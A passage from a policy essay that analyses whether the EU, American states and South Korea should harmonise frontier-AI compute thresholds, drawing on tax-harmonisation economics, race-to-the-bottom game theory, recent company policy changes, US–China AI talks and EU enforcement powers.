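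Suppose the EU, the three American states together and South Korea each get a third of the weight. The average exponent is then (25 + 26 + 26)/3 = 25.67, which corresponds to a threshold of 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The standard deviation is 0.47, or a factor of about three. A common threshold could improve on the current ones only if competition and ignored spillovers had made thresholds at least three times too high on average. Such a threshold would be at most 10^(25.67 − 0.47), or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Other weights give somewhat different results.

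| Weights | Average threshold | Standard deviation | Loosening needed | Highest efficient common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third each for the EU, the American states and South Korea | 4.6 × 10^25 | 0.47 | 3.0-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| A fifth each for the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea | 6.3 × 10^25 | 0.40 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Half for the EU | 3.2 × 10^25 | 0.50 | 3.2-fold | 10^25 |
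| Two thirds for the EU | 2.2 × 10^25 | 0.47 | 3.0-fold | 7 × 10^24 |

Hines weights countries by GDP, which would give the EU more than half the weight here. An efficient common threshold would then be at or below the EU's current one.

A threefold loosening means that the EU would have chosen a threshold of about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and California about 3.4 × 10^25, if each had known that all other jurisdictions would match it. The difference is large for California, but not absurd.

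The calculation shows more clearly which common thresholds to avoid. With a third of the weight each, harmonising at the average of 4.6 × 10^25 would bring the drawbacks of uniformity without correcting any loosening. Harmonising at 10^26 would be worse, because it would loosen the average further, yet it is the easiest number to agree on, since only the EU would have to change. If everyone adopted the EU's 10^25 instead, governments would gain overall as long as the loosening was more than 3.2-fold. The ideal choice of 1.6 × 10^25 requires almost as much loosening, threefold, so there would be little reason to negotiate a new number.

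If governments match half of each other's changes, as in Hines's stronger case, the loosening must be fivefold and the common threshold can be at most about 9 × 10^24.

### How far to trust these figures

The calculation leaves out countries that have no threshold, such as the UK and Japan. Including them would require choosing an arbitrary number for "none". Suppose the UK and Japan join the EU, the American states and South Korea with equal weights. The loosening needed is 5.6-fold if "none" counts as 10^27 FLOP, 16-fold at 10^28, and about 140-fold at 10^30. Yet thresholds of 10^28 and 10^30 amount to the same policy, since both are above every existing model. The highest efficient common threshold is much less sensitive to this choice, and stays between 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^25 in all three cases.

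Leaving these countries out also has a drawback. Hines finds that harmonisation within a group is less likely to help its members, because competition from outsiders continues. Partial harmonisation works best when the group covers most of the world or when its members would have chosen similar rules anyway. For frontier AI, the group's share of developers probably matters more than its share of GDP. An agreement between the EU, the three states and South Korea would cover several leading American companies, but not the Chinese developers of open-weight models.

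Another problem is that the same threshold can trigger very different duties. Similarly, two countries with the same headline tax rate may allow different deductions. Hines calculates that across 35 countries in 2020, the standard deviation was 3.9 points for headline rates but 5.2 points for effective rates, which account for such differences. Headline rates would therefore have understated the loosening needed by about a quarter. Nobody has calculated an "effective threshold" for AI that combines the number with the duties. Since the EU has both the lowest threshold and some of the heaviest duties, the real spread in strictness is probably wider than 0.47 suggests.

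The squared loss is perhaps the weakest assumption. It is a reasonable approximation for taxes, where a slightly wrong rate does slightly more harm, and Hines notes that there is little evidence of anything more complicated. Catastrophic harm could instead change abruptly at a particular threshold. Suppose the dangerous models of a given year each take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and leaving them untested causes expected harm of $10 billion. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 4 × 10^25 would prevent none of this harm, and lowering it further to 2 × 10^25 would prevent all of it. Under a squared loss, most of the benefit could come from the first change. If the dangerous models took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a common threshold of 1.6 × 10^25 would miss all of them.

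The possibility of catastrophe also makes a threshold that is too high worse than one that is too low. A threshold ten times too high may let a dangerous model through unexamined, while one ten times too low puts paperwork and testing costs on companies with fairly harmless models. This favours a lower common threshold than the calculation suggests, provided the duties are light enough for developers of harmless models to bear.

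The rule also assumes that governments' laws reflect what they want, but South Korea, New York and Illinois at least partly copied their thresholds. If they did so to save effort or help companies, and would have preferred something else, their preferences differ more than their thresholds do, and a uniform threshold would suit them less well than the rule implies.

Accidental differences between thresholds would have the opposite effect. All five thresholds are exact powers of ten, which suggests that legislators picked round numbers instead of calculating the best one. Suppose each government aimed at the threshold that suited it and missed by a random amount. If these misses accounted for half of the observed variance, moving every country to the average would remove as much loss as it caused. Any loosening could then justify a common threshold. Five thresholds, with a lot of copying between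 them, are too few to show how much of the variance is accidental.

The figure of three is therefore too uncertain to show whether harmonisation is worthwhile. There is a stronger case that a common threshold should be well below the current average if competition and ignored spillovers have loosened national ones.

### How a common rule can come out weaker

Hines's test measures success by governments' own objectives, which may differ from the public's. McAusland (2003), in *Harmonizing Emissions Policy in Symmetric Countries*, shows that when an industry has more political influence than its share of the population, harmonising tailpipe standards can make both the environment and overall welfare worse. These standards limit the pollution that products such as cars emit in use. The harm can occur even though her two countries are identical, so a common standard could suit each as well as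 a national one.

Harmonising changes what each government wants in three ways:

- **Pollution from abroad.** A stricter common standard also cuts the neighbour's emissions, some of which cross the border. This makes governments want a stricter standard.
- **Pushing pollution out.** With separate standards, a country can be strict in order to drive the sale and use of dirty products abroad. With a common standard it can't, so this reason for strictness disappears.
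- **Who bears the cost.** With separate standards, producers can avoid a strict rule at home by exporting their dirtier products. A common standard closes this escape, and more of the cost falls on producers. A government that mainly represents producers then wants a weaker standard.

The table uses her formulas to compare the pollution limits a government would choose. A limit of 1 is best for both countries together, and higher numbers are laxer. The figures assume that a 1% price rise cuts demand by 2% and that a 1% tighter limit cuts output by 0.5%.

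| Share of pollution that crosses the border | Whom the government represents | Separate limits | Common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Average citizens | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 20% | People with twice the average stake in the industry | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 90% | Average citizens | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| 90% | People with twice the average stake in the industry | 1.97 | 1.38 |

When the industry is influential and little pollution crosses the border, the common limit is even laxer than the separate limits, which are already too lax. When most of the pollution crosses, harmonising helps despite the industry's influence, though the common limit is still 38% too high.

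McAusland also considers governments that can tax dirty production directly and so no longer need strict standards to push pollution abroad. Harmonising can then make things worse even if all pollution crosses the border, but only if the industry is very influential. Under the same assumption about demand, the government would have to represent people with more than three times the average stake.

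AI companies can avoid strict national thresholds in a similar way. A developer facing strict rules at home might offer a model with fewer safeguards abroad, or release it there first. If one threshold applied everywhere, making it stricter would affect the developer's whole market, so the developer would have more reason to lobby against a strict threshold. This lobbying is most dangerous when harms stay mostly within the country where people use the model. For published models, whose harms cross borders easily, the benefit of controlling other countries' releases is more likely to outweigh the risk from lobbying.

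The comparison with cars is loose, because the companies in McAusland's model can't move their factories to another country and the model has no rare disasters. But it shows that similar countries can't assume a common threshold is harmless just because it would suit them all equally well. They also need to ask who will influence where it is set.

### What countries learn from different rules

Even if governments all wanted the same result, they might not know which threshold would achieve it. Setting different thresholds lets them compare the results. Economists call this laboratory federalism, and Oates (1999), in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism*, lists it among the field's main research topics. Majone sees competition between governments as a process of discovery, valuable because nobody can predict which approach will work best. He cites an account of China's economic growth in which Beijing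 let regions try different policies and expanded the ones that worked.

Countries could gain a lot from comparing the results of different thresholds. Suppose three countries know that the best threshold is either 10^25 or 10^26, think both equally likely, and would each lose $1 billion a year by using the wrong one. If some choose each threshold, they can compare results and all switch to the better one after two years. On average, one and a half countries have the wrong threshold during that time, at a total cost of $3 billion. If they all choose the same threshold, they have no results from the other to compare and may take six years to notice a mistake. There is a 50% chance that all three are wrong, so the expected cost over those six years is $9 billion.

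Governments can learn from different thresholds only if the results differ by country. In 1932, the American judge Louis Brandeis praised a state's freedom to try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. A lax AI threshold may put other countries at risk, because people anywhere can misuse a dangerous open-weight model. Governments would therefore learn little about whose threshold was better by comparing the number of attacks in each country.

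Rare disasters are also hard to learn from. If a lax threshold meant a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a strict one meant 0.5%, the difference would be one catastrophe every 200 years on average. Governments can't wait that long for evidence, and they wouldn't want to gather it by letting catastrophes happen.

Regulators can learn much more about costs and procedures. From 2027, New York and Illinois will have a much shorter deadline for incident reports than California. If this leads to hasty reports that developers later have to correct, the problem should be visible within a few years. Illinois's audits will show how much outside checks cost and whether they find anything that California's rules miss. These comparisons are easier because the three states share a compute threshold, so their rules apply to the same models. Regulators could therefore learn more from a common threshold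 with different duties than from different thresholds.

Governments also tend to experiment too little, because each can wait for the others and copy the results. Others can learn from these experiments only if governments publish what they find. Majone describes how voters can judge their own government by comparing it with others, but says an EU scheme for exchanging policy experience did little to help them, partly because it largely excluded national parliaments. Comparing AI rules would be just as difficult if incident reports and audit findings stayed confidential.

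### One mistake everywhere

A common threshold also means that if the number is wrong, it is wrong in every country. Hines's formula can include this. If the common rule misses its best level by ε, the gain from harmonising falls to

Δ² − σ² − ε²

If the EU, the American states and South Korea each get a third of the weight, a perfectly chosen common threshold needs a threefold loosening to be worthwhile. The loosening has to be about 4.7-fold if the common threshold is three times too high or too low, and nearly 13-fold if it is wrong by a factor of ten.

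A common threshold that is right at first can also become outdated. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year, and national governments would have lowered their thresholds to keep up, but a treaty could not lower its threshold that quickly. If the original loosening was fourfold, the treaty would leave governments better off at first but worse off after one year without an update.

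Separate thresholds do not always protect against mistakes. Suppose three regulators each have a 20% chance of choosing a threshold that misses a certain type of dangerous model, and a common threshold would have the same chance of missing it. Whether separate thresholds are safer than a common one then depends on how one country's mistake affects the others.

| Effect of a mistake | Three separate thresholds | One common threshold |
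|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs only if all three miss the model | 0.8% chance of harm | 20% chance of harm |
| Harm occurs everywhere if any one misses it | 49% chance of harm | 20% chance of harm |
| Each country suffers only from its own mistake | 0.6 countries harmed on average | 0.6 countries harmed on average |

The top row fits a company that sells the same model in all three countries and, as in the Brussels effect, applies one regulator's fix everywhere. With different thresholds, one regulator can then catch what another misses. The middle row fits a published model, which is the weakest-link case because any one of the three regulators could let it out.

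The top row's figure of 0.8% also depends on the regulators making their mistakes independently. If two of them copied the third, together they would have the same 20% risk as a common threshold. The five existing compute thresholds contain only two different values, so they offer fewer backups than five independent thresholds would. If regulators chose those two values independently, and each value had a 20% risk of missing the dangerous model, the chance that both would miss it would be 4%.

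A common threshold might be less error-prone if governments pooled their best experts to set it. If this reduced the risk of a mistake from 20% to 10%, the common threshold would also do better than national ones in the bottom row. It would still do much worse in the top row, where separate regulators can make up for each other's mistakes.

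## Do differing thresholds start a race to weaker rules?

Under Hines's rule, the case for a common threshold depends on how far competition and ignored spillovers have loosened national thresholds. The competitive part is usually called a race to the bottom, but people use the phrase for two claims. One is that developers move to wherever the rules are weakest (regulatory arbitrage), so governments relax their rules to keep or attract them. The other is that governments avoid strict rules for fear that another country will take the technological lead, even if no developer moves.

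### Two races and one dilemma

Both claims are based on the same game. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes it for two countries that could race to build AI as capable as the best humans in every field. The table uses the paper's payoffs, with "lax" for a country that races and "strict" for one that holds back.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
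| A is lax | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and 2 by being lax. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose lax rules and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both were strict. The lone lax country gets 4 in the relocation version because it attracts the other's developers, and in the technology version because it takes the lead.

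Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong for AI. A country that races alone may not gain a lasting advantage, since rivals can steal its models or train on their outputs, and racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner too. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. A country then gains nothing by loosening its rules while its rival stays strict, so two strict countries have no reason to change. Two lax countries also stay as they are, because a country that tightened its rules alone would drop from 1 to 0, so each needs to trust that the other will be strict too.

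The dilemma can also disappear if the countries play repeatedly. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the countries choose every year and each responds to the other's weakening by staying lax from then on. A country that weakens its rules gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. This is worthwhile only if it values each year's payoff at less than 50% of the previous year's. If the other country takes two years to notice, that figure rises to 71%, so the countries must be more patient to keep their rules strict.

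Relocating also makes sense only if it frees the developer from the rule. A company can escape a minimum wage or a limit on factory pollution by moving its factory, because those rules apply where the factory is. The EU's duties for frontier models apply to any developer whose models reach users in the EU, so a company that moved from Paris to Dubai but kept its European customers would have the same duties. If a jurisdiction's rules cost a developer $25 million a year for selling there and $5 million for working there, moving away while still selling there would save only the $5 million. Regulatory arbitrage is more plausible for rules on the training run itself, or on models used only internally, because these may depend on where the developer works.

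### When rivals slow down without a law

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking AI companies would voluntarily hold back. In their model, each company chooses at every moment a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety level, which is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below this level. When it is above the level, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk rises as the gap widens.

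A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow at rate α − β if both develop at full speed. Suppose both start at the safety level and discount future profits at rate r.

1. **Pacing.** Both develop at speed g, exactly as fast as safety. They face no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). For each dollar of current profit, this is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).
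2. **Racing.** Profits grow at α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant risk of disaster λ reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). If the risk rises over time, λ is the constant risk that would give racing the same value. Fudenberg and Koh call this the effective hazard.
3. **Comparison.** Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β). This simplifies to

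λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth the companies give up by pacing. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.4, profits grow at 0.4 if the companies race and 0.2 if they pace, so the effective hazard has to be at least 0.2 per unit of time. If the unit is a year and the hazard is constant, that is an 18% chance of disaster in the first year. The figure is high partly because the companies lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

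Above a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, a company with a lead would sometimes slow down even if its rival never did. This cutoff is higher than the first because a company that slows down alone gives up growth while its rival keeps growing. If α = 1 and β = 0.6, it is 0.5. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions.

| Effective hazard | Chance of disaster in the first year of racing | Can both keep racing? | Can both keep pacing? |
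|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Below 18% | Yes | No |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% to 39% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.5 | Above 39% | No | Yes |

"Yes" means that neither company could gain by departing from the pattern on its own.

In the low-risk region, both companies would rather race than pace together, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, though the result may be terrible for the public. In the other two regions, pacing is better for both companies and they can sustain it, but in the middle region they can also get stuck racing.

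Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If the companies are level, pacing together is worth 0.4 for each unit of current profit and racing is worth about 0.345. If one company has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. The leader will therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same.

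Faster progress in safety helps, because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If the hazard is constant and g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs halve, to 0.1 and 0.25. But if capabilities are already far above the safety level, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because safety would take too long to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh model companies, and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the US and China. Applying the model to governments seems to require two changes. A government would lose much more than profits in a disaster, so it should be willing to pace at a lower risk. It may also suffer more from a rival's progress, for example if it fears military defeat. Suppose β rises from 0.6 to 1.6 and α from 1 to 2, so that α − β is still 0.4. The lower cutoff stays at 0.2, so hostile governments could still sustain a common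 pace at the same level of risk as before. But the upper cutoff doubles to 1, so racing would remain stable up to twice the previous level of risk.

### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each company sees immediately what the other can do. In practice, developers use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. A rival learns about the model only when the company deploys it. A company that secretly switches from pacing to racing therefore builds up a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead afterwards.

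In the low-risk region, pacing is impossible even without a lag. In the high-risk region, it is possible however long the lag is, and between the two it is possible only if the lag is short enough. The table applies the paper's formula to the case with cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5, assuming a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.5 a year.

| Effective hazard | Longest lag at which both can keep pacing |
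|---|---|
| 0.2 | None |
| 0.25 | 7 months |
| 0.3 | 14 months |
| 0.4 | 35 months |
| 0.5 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.25, companies that could see each other's work within six months would pace, while those that needed a year would race, even though all of them would prefer to pace together. Secrecy brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators report on internal models. Governments face the same problem with one another, and a common threshold would do little to solve it without some means of verification.

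### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost every economically relevant field) or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, which the paper sets at 1.

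Suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, racing is then worth the risk only if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above that ratio, each state will pause if the other does, and above a ratio of 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. The table shows how these figures change with the assumptions.

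| Assumptions, for equal states | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much uncertainty about the outcome | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". Two equal states can be in three of them. In Preemption, which lies below the lower figure, both race. In Trust, between the two figures, each will pause only if it expects the other to, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. In Safe Harmony, above the higher figure, both pause.

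The remaining world, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it pauses whatever its rival does once a catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The weaker state keeps racing until that ratio reaches 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance of winning that it would not otherwise have. Between those two ratios, a leading country would adopt a strict threshold in its own interest and its main rival would not follow.

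Some assumptions make a pause look better than it might be. In the formulas, a state that pauses can still win, and without any risk, so "pausing" is closer to careful development that always succeeds than to an indefinite ban. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys that asked researchers about several kinds of bad outcome. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

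Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would move them towards a pause. They cite public opinion, warnings from researchers, the 2023 US executive order and the AI safety institutes governments have founded since. But President Trump revoked that order, and researchers' and voters' concern doesn't show how a government weighs a catastrophe against losing its lead.

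### A weak rule on the wrong company

Weak rules can lower safety even without a race between countries. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's system for a particular use. Both companies can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. The paper finds that a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement.

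A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns $2 million, which the companies split equally, and that a company's cost in millions is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 units, the product has a safety of 1, and each makes a profit of $0.75 million. Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 0.9. The developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work:

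| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| At least 0.9 in the final product | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0.9 million | $0.09 million |
| At least 0.55 from the developer and 1.1 in the final product | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | $0.80 million | $0.80 million |

The last rule makes the product safer and both companies richer. Each company benefits from the other's spending on safety, but neither would spend that much unless the other was also required to. Laufer and colleagues find the same effect when they let the companies bargain over the revenue and invest in performance as well as safety.

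The model has one regulator and no borders, but extending it to several countries suggests a problem for those that import AI. If a government can regulate only the local companies that adapt a foreign developer's models, a weak local requirement could encourage the developer to do less. A frontier threshold avoids this if it puts duties on the developer wherever it is based, as the EU's does.

### Does deregulating win the lead?

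The second kind of race assumes that a country gains from weaker rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that this assumption depends on three claims, all of which he rejects: that a burst of faster development leads to a lasting advantage, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that getting ahead improves security more than hasty deployment harms it.

His evidence is strongest on how long a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though America had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Most estimates put the lag of open-weight models at well under a year, which also suggests that leads are short-lived. This can support either side, because a country that is only a few months ahead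 gains little lasting advantage by dropping its rules but could also lose its lead through a few months' delay.

Abiri's evidence on the cost of regulation comes mostly from other industries. The median time that America's drug regulator took to review a new medicine fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months in 2012–2022, after reforms that included fees to fund reviews. This suggests that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but 9.9 months would still be a very long delay for an AI developer. Companies that tested products in a British scheme for financial start-ups raised 15% more funding, but a regulator helping companies test products is quite different from one requiring them to evaluate a frontier model. Abiri also acknowledges a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

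On security, he argues that a race spreads dangerous capabilities to adversaries within months and leaves everyone with fewer safeguards. This is plausible for open-weight models and models a rival can steal. It is less convincing for a model that a government keeps secret and secure, because a few months of exclusive use of a powerful cyber capability might be very valuable to that government.

Nagrath argues the opposite, that the EU's rules weaken American companies against Chinese ones. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, seven are American and one is European. The EU bases its maximum fines on worldwide revenue, up to 7% for the worst violations. For Microsoft, whose revenue was $281.7 billion in the 2025 financial year, that would be $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it expected from AI. Chinese companies sell little in Europe, and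 Nagrath expects them to spend what they save on innovation and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

The 7% maximum fine applies to prohibited uses of AI. For developers of general-purpose models the maximum is 3%, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft. A company that complies pays no fine, so the cost of complying is more relevant. Chinese companies would have the same duties if they sold comparable models in Europe. American companies bear more of the cost mainly because they have nearly all the customers there, and those customers help pay for it.

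Unilateral rules could still make a country less competitive if they applied only to its own developers, or if they delayed new models everywhere. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and a new testing rule delays each of its releases by one month but does not delay the rival's. The lead falls to five months, but it does not keep shrinking unless the rule also slows the development of later models. If the rule slowed development by 10%, the developer would lose more than a month of progress every year, and the lead would be gone in about five years.

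### What governments and companies have done

The evidence that companies relocate to avoid regulation is mostly threats and stated intentions. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British start-up founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The problems the survey identified included access to capital and talent, so any founders who left might do so for reasons other than regulation. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice. In a consultation on copyright, OpenAI also told the British government that regulation affects where companies train models, but the place of training can matter more for copyright than for most frontier duties. Meta withheld some models from European companies, but this did not require it to move its research.

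Abiri cites a 2017 review of research on environmental rules, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that the rules' effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is reassuring for AI because factories can escape local pollution rules by moving, while a developer that sells in the EU cannot escape most of its duties there by moving. Companies can also escape labour standards by moving, so a race between countries with cheap labour would be weak evidence about frontier AI. But a small effect on companies does not prove that governments leave their rules alone, since governments may respond to feared losses that never happen.

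Governments have recently both weakened and strengthened AI rules. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. This fits the idea that governments relax rules when they worry about competitiveness. But the EU kept its compute threshold and its duties for frontier models, even though the race for technological leadership is most intense there.

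The evidence from American states is just as mixed. New York cut its penalties and moved closer to California's rules before its law took effect, but a few months later Illinois added its yearly audit. A race to the bottom could explain New York's change, but so could a wish to spare companies two sets of definitions. Illinois's audit is hard to explain as part of such a race. In Congress, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned in 2025 that America would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law, but the argument shows that fear of losing the lead influences American politicians.

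China does not fit the pattern of a simple race to weaker rules either. Abiri reports that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023 and that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. China accepted that delay despite its rivalry with America, though largely because it wanted to control what chatbots say.

Companies' policies offer clearer evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This matches the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company slows down only if it expects its rivals to do the same.

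California holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves. If competition leads a company to weaken its framework, the rule California applies to that company also weakens, without any change to the law. The company must explain the change publicly, but the law does not let the state hold it to the old version. A race to the bottom could therefore happen even if the compute threshold stays the same.

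In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh note the objection that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. The statements are also easy to make, and a company in the middle region would sincerely support a joint slowdown while continuing to race until it happened.

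A comparison over time is missing. To show regulatory arbitrage, researchers would need to know where developers trained, stored and first released their models before and after a law took effect, and to separate the effect of regulation from the effects of electricity prices, chip supply and access to staff. To show that governments were racing, they would need cases where one government loosened a rule because another had. The American frontier laws are at most a year old, so there has been little time for either kind of evidence to appear.

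### The US–China dialogue

The US and China matter most in a race for technological leadership, and both have resisted binding international limits. Abiri reports that American officials expect authoritarian rivals to ignore a cap on frontier models, while China warns against any framework that would contain its progress. But in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

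According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

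Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the most specific result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, by China's account, Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump also said he and Xi had agreed to create some shared safety mechanisms, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls these "minimum guardrails", a term that could mean anything from a shared test to a general promise.

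None of these commitments sets a frontier threshold or limits how fast either country develops AI. The military commitment covers how armed forces use AI, not which models developers may train. Through an incident channel, each government would learn about accidents after they happened, but not what the other's developers were building in secret. Exchanging test methods is more promising, because the two countries would need a common test to apply a shared capability threshold.

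Meanwhile, the competition continued. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in the week of the summit, the US tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The day after meeting Xi, Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. He suggested that chip exports had helped other countries catch up.

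Talks could help a great deal if the US and China are in a position like Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. But better communication will not persuade a government that thinks the risk is too low to justify slowing down. Trump and Xi were due to have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

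## How can a threshold be enforced outside the country that sets it?

Even if the United States and China agreed on a threshold, each would want to know whether the other was enforcing it. If one government enforces a common rule and another does not, developers face two different rules in practice.

Suppose the five jurisdictions with compute thresholds adopted the same number and the same testing duty. A developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion is tempted to skip a test that would cost $20 million. If it did, it would have a 20% chance of receiving the maximum fine in each jurisdiction.

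| Jurisdiction | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| California, New York and Illinois, for a first violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| South Korea | About $21,000 | About $4,000 |

The expected fine exceeds the cost of the test only in the EU. In California, the developer would have to commit 100 separate violations before its expected fines reached $20 million.

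The chance of getting caught also varies between countries. If two countries could each impose a $1.5 billion fine, but one caught 20% of violations and the other 2%, the expected fine for a violation would be $300 million in the first and $30 million in the second. The EU has one privacy law, but 27 national authorities enforce it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that this arrangement has slowed enforcement, and that critics say some of the authorities are inconsistent and lack resources. For general-purpose AI models, the EU avoids this problem by leaving enforcement to the Commission.

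A government can try to enforce its threshold abroad through access to its market, control of chips and data centres, or inspections, which require the host country's consent. Market access puts pressure on companies that want to sell in that market, while chip controls put pressure on countries that depend on foreign suppliers.

### Access to the EU market

The EU has gone furthest in using market access. Its rules bind any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the European Commission explains. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them through three powers, which Christoph describes as a sequence of escalating steps:

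- **Information.** The AI Office can demand documents about a model and how the developer trained it.
- **Evaluation.** It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- **Measures.** It can tell the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

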